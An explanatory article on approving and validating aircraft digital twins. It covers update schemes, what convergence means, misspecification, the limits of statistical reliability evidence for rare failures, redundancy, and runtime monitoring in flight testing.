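Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the case is complete, and describe it as a map of the evidence they still have to produce. They argue for the accuracy of a training environment, not the safety of a deployed system, and leave out EASA's objectives on safety, security and explainability. Anyone adapting the case to an aircraft would need to add what could happen when the twin is wrong, how quickly people would notice, and what would protect the crew in the meantime.

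A well-structured argument can still rest on weak evidence. For average flight paths, the minimum requirement is that the new model should outperform BADA, which would show an improvement but not that the model is accurate enough for a particular use. The learned corrections come from flights between July and September 2019, so engineers would need separate evidence that the corrections work for winter traffic or today's flying practices. Writing the argument out lets a reviewer find such gaps and ask about them.

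### Ways to combine approval with updating

Engineers can let a twin change in several ways while keeping its supporting evidence valid. The most conventional is to collect data continuously but release a new frozen version only at planned intervals, validating each version separately. This is close to what EASA and the FAA already expect for machine-learned components.

The drawback is that the aircraft can change while engineers validate a frozen version. The invented aircraft's pitch stiffness starts at a magnitude of 0.80 and falls by 0.01 per flight. If engineers freeze a version and then fly ten flights to validate it, the model's stiffness will be 0.10 too high by the end, or about 12 per cent of the original value. Few healthy aircraft change so fast, but a damaged one might. Engineers could spot the trend in the validation flights by looking at the residuals in order, instead of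 checking only whether each was within tolerance.

A faster method is to agree in advance how far the twin may change. Suppose engineers show that the aircraft stays safe in every planned manoeuvre for any pitch stiffness between −0.90 and −0.70. The regulator could then approve that range together with the updating method, and the twin's stiffness value could change within the range without a new approval. If an update would move the value outside the range, the software would reject it and alert the engineers. The weakening aircraft would trigger that alert after about ten flights, so the limits would also help to detect damage.

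Certified aircraft navigation systems already do something similar, using Kalman filters whose position estimates change constantly while the algorithm stays fixed. A twin's estimates are harder to bound because they affect predictions for conditions nobody has flown. A computer can easily check all 1,024 combinations of the highest and lowest values of ten coefficients, but the worst case may lie between them. Limits on a neural network's individual weights would mean little, so engineers would have to limit the size of its correction instead. The regulator would still need evidence that the physics-based model plus the largest permitted correction was safe.

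Neither EASA nor the FAA has set out a procedure for approving such a range for a machine-learned part. The nearest idea in the FAA's plans is runtime assurance, in which a monitor keeps a system's output within preset limits and a backup takes over if necessary. The FAA asks why, if the backup can guarantee safety, it shouldn't be used all the time. For a twin, the answer might be that the backup is less useful because it has wider margins.

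The third method is to run two twins. A frozen twin is the approved version and sets the official limits. Engineers update a live twin after each flight and use it to decide what to test next and to see when the frozen twin is out of date. The team can use the live twin to add caution but never to relax the approved limits. If the frozen twin's limit is 280 knots and the live twin predicts that the elevator error at that speed will be too large, the crew waits. If the live twin predicts that 290 knots would be safe, the limit stays at 280 until the engineers have validated a new release.

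| Method | What the regulator approves | How quickly the twin can follow the aircraft | Main weakness | Fit with EASA and FAA positions in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen releases | Each version | Slowly | Uses many validation flights and falls behind between releases | Good |
| Updates within agreed bounds | A range and an updating method | Quickly, inside the range | Hard to prove the whole range safe | No agreed method for machine-learned parts |
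| Live twin advises, frozen twin carries approval | The frozen version | Quickly for advice, slowly for limits | People may trust the live twin too much | Good, if the advice cannot loosen a limit |

The pair of twins suits flight testing best, because it gives engineers early warnings without using ten flights for every update. Its weakness is that engineers who know the frozen twin is out of date may start to follow the live one instead. EASA warns that people can trust such systems too much or too little. "More cautious" also needs a definition for each manoeuvre, since abandoning a take-off at high speed can be more dangerous than continuing.

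If updates could only add caution until they were validated on other flights, Gulfstream could not have raised the G650's predicted stall angle near the ground from 12.7 to 13.1 degrees without that validation. But in the G650 accident the wing stalled well below even the old figure, so only lowering the prediction would have helped.

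## Can a twin converge enough for safety-critical decisions?

Regulators could approve each version of a twin or a range within which it may change, but either approval is of little use unless the twin's predictions are accurate enough for the decisions that depend on them. Brunton and colleagues wanted engineers to keep testing and updating a V-22 twin until it converged, but set no threshold for convergence. Engineers use "converge" for four things, only one of which is agreement with the aircraft.

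### Four things that can converge

| What settles | How engineers check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The numerical solution | Refine the computing grid or time step until the answer stops changing | The equations |
| The parameters | Compare the estimates after successive flights | The form of the model |
| The predictions | Compare forecasts from successive versions of the twin | The form of the model, which all the versions share |
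| The match with the aircraft | Compare forecasts with new measurements | Conditions and quantities that nobody has measured |

According to Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, engineers have good methods for checking the numerical solution. But a finer grid only brings that solution closer to the exact solution of the program's equations, even if those equations leave something out.

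Parameter estimates can settle simply because a Kalman filter that treats the parameters as constant gives each new manoeuvre less weight. Predictions can settle even if the parameter estimates do not, because errors in the coefficients and in the model discrepancy can cancel each other in the conditions already flown.

Safety depends on how well the twin matches the aircraft, and engineers have to establish that match separately for each kind of prediction. Oliver and colleagues point out that Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, yet gives valid predictions wherever its errors do not affect the answer. They therefore assess the validity of predictions rather than of models.

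### More data can mean more confidence in a wrong answer

Suppose that an aircraft flies partly sideways, at a sideslip angle of β degrees, and its fin produces a moment that turns the nose back into the wind. The moment levels off at large angles, but the twin's model is a straight line (the units are invented):

true moment = β − 0.05β²

twin's model = θβ

The crew takes readings spread evenly between 0 and 4 degrees, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. Least squares then gives, on average,

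θ = 1 − 0.05 × (Σβ³ / Σβ²) = 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.85

At 4 degrees the twin predicts a moment of 3.4 and the true value is 3.2, a difference smaller than the noise in one reading. At 8 degrees the true moment is 4.8, and the twin overestimates it by 42 per cent:

| Readings | Estimate of θ | Predicted moment at 8° | Error ÷ stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 ± 0.041 | 6.8 ± 0.33 | 6 |
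| 100 | 0.85 ± 0.013 | 6.8 ± 0.10 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 ± 0.004 | 6.8 ± 0.03 | 61 |

The parameter and the prediction both converge, and the stated uncertainty shrinks, but the error at 8 degrees stays at 2.0.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows in general that if none of the versions a model allows is correct, Bayesian updating concentrates on the version closest to the truth. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. In the fin example, the closest version is the line with the smallest squared error over the angles the crew flew, so data from 0 to 4 degrees cannot correct the prediction at 8 degrees. The stated uncertainty is also unreliable. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that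 when the model is wrong, the share of Bayesian intervals that contain the truth can be arbitrarily far from the stated share.

A general test of the residuals would probably miss the problem. With 100 readings, the chi-square test at the 5 per cent level would detect the misfit only about one time in six. If an engineer thought to add a β² term and test whether it was needed, the chance of detecting the misfit would be about 85 per cent. More data therefore helps if engineers use it to compare different forms of model, but not if they only use it to refine the coefficients of one.

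### Why a learned correction may not carry over

Engineers could instead fit a discrepancy model to the residuals, which would remove the small error below 4 degrees, but they would have no residuals to fit at 8 degrees. *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* (2018) warns that a discrepancy learned in one set of conditions may not apply in another. A large correction where the true discrepancy is zero creates an error the original model did not have.

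Oliver and colleagues describe a different problem, which can occur even when flight conditions stay the same. A discrepancy model corrects the quantity that engineers measured, but a safety decision often depends on one they could not measure. If the twin's elevator angle is wrong by half a degree, a half-degree correction fixes the elevator prediction, but engineers still don't know how to correct the predicted load on a bolt in the tail.

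Researchers are trying to make these corrections safer to extrapolate. *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026) builds the correction from intermediate quantities in the model's calculation, selects which to use, and limits the correction's size. The method predicted better than the existing calibration on a nuclear physics problem. The size limit prevents wild corrections, but it could also prevent a large one that is needed, as in the fin example at 8 degrees.

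### What failure-free hours can show

Predicting typical behaviour is easier than showing that something almost never happens. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, independently of one another, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0/n

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that if the true rate were above such a bound, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5 per cent. This differs from a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what engineers believed beforehand.

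| Hours without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | One per 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 | One per 100,000 hours |
| 90 million | One per 30 million hours |
| 3 billion | One per billion hours |

A fleet of a thousand aircraft flies 90 million hours in its lifetime. Even without a failure, that is less than a thirtieth of the 3 billion hours needed to show that the aircraft meet the one-in-a-billion standard for catastrophic system failures. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to log that many hours.

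Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing would take 10 billion hours on average to produce one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

They also could not reach the target by fixing errors and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to the first six bugs removed from an experimental program. By that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A twin that engineers correct after each large residual is likely to show the same pattern, because frequent errors appear early and rare ones remain.

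In Littlewood and Strigini (1993), *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the same difficulty appears as a prediction. For an observer with no prior knowledge,

chance of surviving t more hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. A system that has run for 3,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running for another 3,000, but only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of completing the fleet's 90 million.

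All of this assumes that the test hours are independent and resemble real use. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examined an assessor who doubts that successive tests are independent. As failure-free tests accumulate, the confidence the assessor can justify under the most cautious assumptions rises at first, then falls towards zero. A reliable system would produce a very long run of successes, but so could an unreliable one whose successes come in long runs.

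### How a small error in the spread changes a rare event

A twin seems to offer a way round the long wait. Engineers could measure a load on ordinary flights, calculate its average and spread, and work out how often it would exceed the strength of the part. If the loads follow a normal distribution and the limit is six standard deviations above the average, a load exceeds the limit about once in a billion flights. The answer is extremely sensitive to the spread:

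| True spread compared with the estimate | Distance to the limit in true standard deviations | Flights exceeding the limit | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6.0 | 1 in 1 billion | – |
| 10% larger | 5.5 | 1 in 41 million | 25 times |
| 20% larger | 5.0 | 1 in 3.5 million | 290 times |
| 50% larger | 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 | 32,000 times |

With 30 independent measurements, the estimated spread has about an 11 per cent chance of being low enough for the 20 per cent row to apply. If the spread is right but the twin's average is too low by one standard deviation, the risk also rises by a factor of 290.

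More flights would give accurate estimates of the average and spread, but not necessarily of the distribution's shape. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) fit a normal distribution to data from a different distribution. With enough data, the fitted average and spread become exactly right, but the calculated probability of an event six standard deviations out can still be too small by a factor of 14 million. They call this comparison "almost perversely extreme" because such data would obviously not be normal. Their more realistic concern is a distribution that looks normal in the middle but has much fatter tails.

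A made-up example shows how easily that could happen. Suppose that on one flight in a thousand, rough air triples the spread of the loads. The overall standard deviation rises by only 0.4 per cent, but exceeding the limit becomes about 23,000 times as likely. After a thousand flights, the crew would probably have met the rough air at most once, and the load on such a flight would have a two-in-three chance of being within three ordinary standard deviations of the mean.

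### Margins, redundancy and physical laws

Engineers have long managed uncertainty by building in extra strength, and these margins work very well against errors of limited size. If the true spread might be 20 per cent larger than the estimate, moving the limit from 6 to 7.2 estimated standard deviations restores the one-in-a-billion figure. But if engineers know nothing about the shape of the distribution, their only guarantee is Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with finite variance. To guarantee the same figure, it would require a limit about 32,000 standard deviations from the mean.

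Littlewood and Strigini add that margins work only when a system responds smoothly to a stress engineers can identify. A spar that carries 150 per cent of its load in a test will carry 100 per cent in service. Software often has no such stress, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs. An aircraft and its twin have both kinds of behaviour. Loads usually grow smoothly with speed and weight, but flutter, a stall or a feedback loop like the one that destroyed the Bell 525 can begin abruptly. A load margin is little help if the aircraft enters a condition where the load calculation no longer applies.

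On paper, redundancy offers much higher reliability. In Butler and Finelli's example, three separately written programs run once a second. Each fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only if at least two fail together. If the programs fail independently, the chance of a system failure is about one in 100 million per hour. If their failures are not independent, it could be as high as about 1 per cent per hour.

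Testing cannot settle whether two programs fail together as rarely as they would if their failures were independent. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they really fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably not see it happen. In the best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for all programmers to handle correctly, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail.

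The same cases would be difficult for two twins of the same aircraft, since airflow near the stall is hard for almost every method to model. The twins might also share wind-tunnel data. Combining a twin with something simpler and different, such as a strain limit that disconnects the experimental software, gives a better argument for independence and lets the safety case rely less on the twin. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend designing systems so that their reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that engineers cannot measure accurately.

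Similarly, British guidance for nuclear power in the early 1990s did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If the same limit applied to a twin, a separate safeguard that failed once in 100,000 demands would bring the combined failure rate to one in a billion, provided the two failed independently.

Physical laws can justify some predictions for conditions that haven't been flown. Oliver and colleagues divide a model into highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of momentum, and less reliable "embedded" models, such as a formula for the lift of a tail. They put the discrepancy inside the embedded model, where the error arises, so that the reliable equations can be used to calculate its effect on unmeasured quantities. They rule out using the embedded model outside the range in which it has been calibrated and tested.

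Flight tests can support predictions for manoeuvres the aircraft has never flown, if the part being modelled stays within the range of conditions tested for it. Suppose engineers have tested a tail-lift formula at local airflow angles from −5 to 8 degrees and want to predict the tail load in a pull-up that nobody has flown. The nose rises at 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second, the speed is 100 metres per second and the tail is 15 metres behind the centre of gravity. The rotation adds 0.1 × 15/100 = 0.015 radians, or about 0.9 degrees, to the airflow angle at the tail. If the total angle stays between −5 and 8 degrees, engineers have a reasonable basis for predicting the load.

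The argument fails if the new manoeuvre changes something the formula leaves out, such as compression of the air or the wake of the wing striking the tail. Oliver and colleagues therefore add a final step, after calibration and validation, in which engineers check whether the tests challenged the parts of the model that matter most for the prediction. This is the most useful reply for a twin because it shows which predictions physics can support, although it does not give a failure rate.

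### Counting what engineers already believe

Airliners enter service after a few thousand flights, and their software rarely causes catastrophes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that the development process already gives certifiers confidence that the software contains no critical faults, and that testing adds to this confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference can be used to calculate how much testing adds under the least favourable assumptions.

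Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describe the reasoning. Let p be the probability, judged before testing, that the software has no dangerous fault. If it has one, it fails on each flight with an unknown probability q. After r flights without failure, the chance of n more is

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(r+n)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^r]

Instead of guessing q, the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest answer. The results depend only on p and on how far ahead the assessor looks:

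| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | As many flights again | 10 times as many | 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

Certifiers can also approve flights in stages instead of approving the whole lifetime at once. After 1,000 test flights, they might approve the first 10,000 flights in service, then use the 11,000 failure-free flights to support 110,000 more. Five such steps would cover more than 160 million flights. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "bootstrapping" and present it as an explanation of how certification already works.

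The table also shows the method's weakness. For predictions 100 times ahead, the result is hardly higher than the assessor's initial confidence, so the case depends on the evidence for that initial figure. For conventional software, the evidence comes from reviews, proofs and tests against a specification. A twin is never free of error in that sense, so engineers would have to argue instead that its error never exceeds the safety margin in any approved condition. There are few ways to support that claim for a learned correction.

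A single failure can also badly weaken the case for reliability. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how much testing is needed for a 99 per cent chance that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely beforehand, a conventional calculation requires 4,602 demands without failure. The paper's cautious version of that prior requires 46,861, and one failure raises the requirement to 52,320. Under some priors, no amount of later success would be enough after a failure.

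When engineers repair software after a failure, the cautious approach is to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. For a twin, this would mean counting every serious miss against the next version as well. Evidence from different conditions adds only a little. In a road-vehicle example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), confidence in the software starts at 80 per cent and rises to 84 per cent after 200 clean scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it to only about 90 per cent, where it levels off.

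### Monitoring and more modest claims

Engineers could also accept that the twin will sometimes be wrong and rely on detecting its errors in flight. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses flight-test results to estimate how well a safeguard works, then updates the estimate with counts of its successes and failures in service. In its example, the safeguard disconnects machine-learned perception when it should not be trusted. Suppose the safeguard works in all 100 tests, then fails 6 of the first 200 times it is needed in service. Starting from a uniform prior, the estimated failure rate rises from 1.0 to 2.3 per cent, and engineers know that their original safety case was too optimistic.

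Monitoring for mismatches between the twin and the aircraft helps only if they appear early enough to act on, and a stall can develop in half a second. Engineers also have to show that the monitor works well enough. To support a claim that it catches 99 per cent of dangerous mismatches, they would have to test it on about 300 without a miss, and they would have to create most of those deliberately.

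A twin's log should also record whether each wrong prediction overestimated or underestimated the margin. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs that record a failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

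The most defensible reply is to use the twin only for claims about typical behaviour. Engineers can measure an average well in a modest number of flights and check it on the next few. They can use the twin to find where safety margins are thin and to plan tests, while other evidence supports the claim that disasters are rare. This removes part of the twin's appeal, because the safety case still needs structural tests, independent safeguards and service experience. The limit also works only if people keep to it after a long run of accurate predictions.

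### Which decisions need how much convergence

| Decision | What has to match the aircraft | Evidence that could be enough | Can a twin support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or inspect | Ordinary behaviour, closely enough to show a change | A record of normal residuals | Yes |
| Choose the next test point | The response one small step beyond the data | Small residuals nearby, and a safe result under every model that fits | Yes, if trouble builds gradually |
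| Replace a test inside the validation domain | One stated quantity, within a stated tolerance | Dozens of held-out test points around the condition | Often |
| Replace a test outside the validation domain | The parts of the model that control the result | Reliable physics, embedded models within their tested ranges, and a margin | Sometimes |
| Claim a failure rate of one in a billion | The extreme tail of the distribution | Billions of hours, or very strong prior evidence | Not from the twin alone |

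A twin needs the least accuracy when it can only make decisions more cautious, because a false alarm wastes a flight or an inspection. When engineers use it to choose the next test point, its prediction has to hold for just one small step, and the crew will soon check it. The twin can be wrong fairly often without causing harm, as long as problems develop slowly enough for the crew to stop. Where flutter or a stall might begin suddenly, even a small step needs evidence from another source, such as a ground test or a more detailed simulation.

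Using a twin to replace a test is more demanding, because nobody will measure the result. Inside the validation domain, if the twin's predictions are within tolerance at all 59 of 59 independent held-out points, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it will miss the tolerance at fewer than 5 per cent of similar points. That rate is acceptable only if the safety margin is large enough that some would remain after a miss. Outside the domain, this estimate no longer applies, so the case for replacing the test depends on the physics and on how well engineers have tested each uncertain part of the model.

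*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest case for calculating a failure rate from a model. Their method fits a surrogate model to a few simulator runs and uses it to choose further runs that reveal where the system fails. It estimated failure probabilities more accurately than other methods, with orders of magnitude fewer runs. The company Xwing was using it to supplement FAA certification of a runway detector for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

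This greatly reduces the computing needed, but it gives the failure rate only in the simulator, under the conditions that engineers assumed. If the spread of real approach angles is 20 per cent larger than in the simulator, a calculated rate of one in a billion could be wrong by the same factor of 290. Littlewood and Strigini quote a 1992 draft of aviation's software standard that set no numerical limits on software errors, because no available method could give enough confidence in the result.
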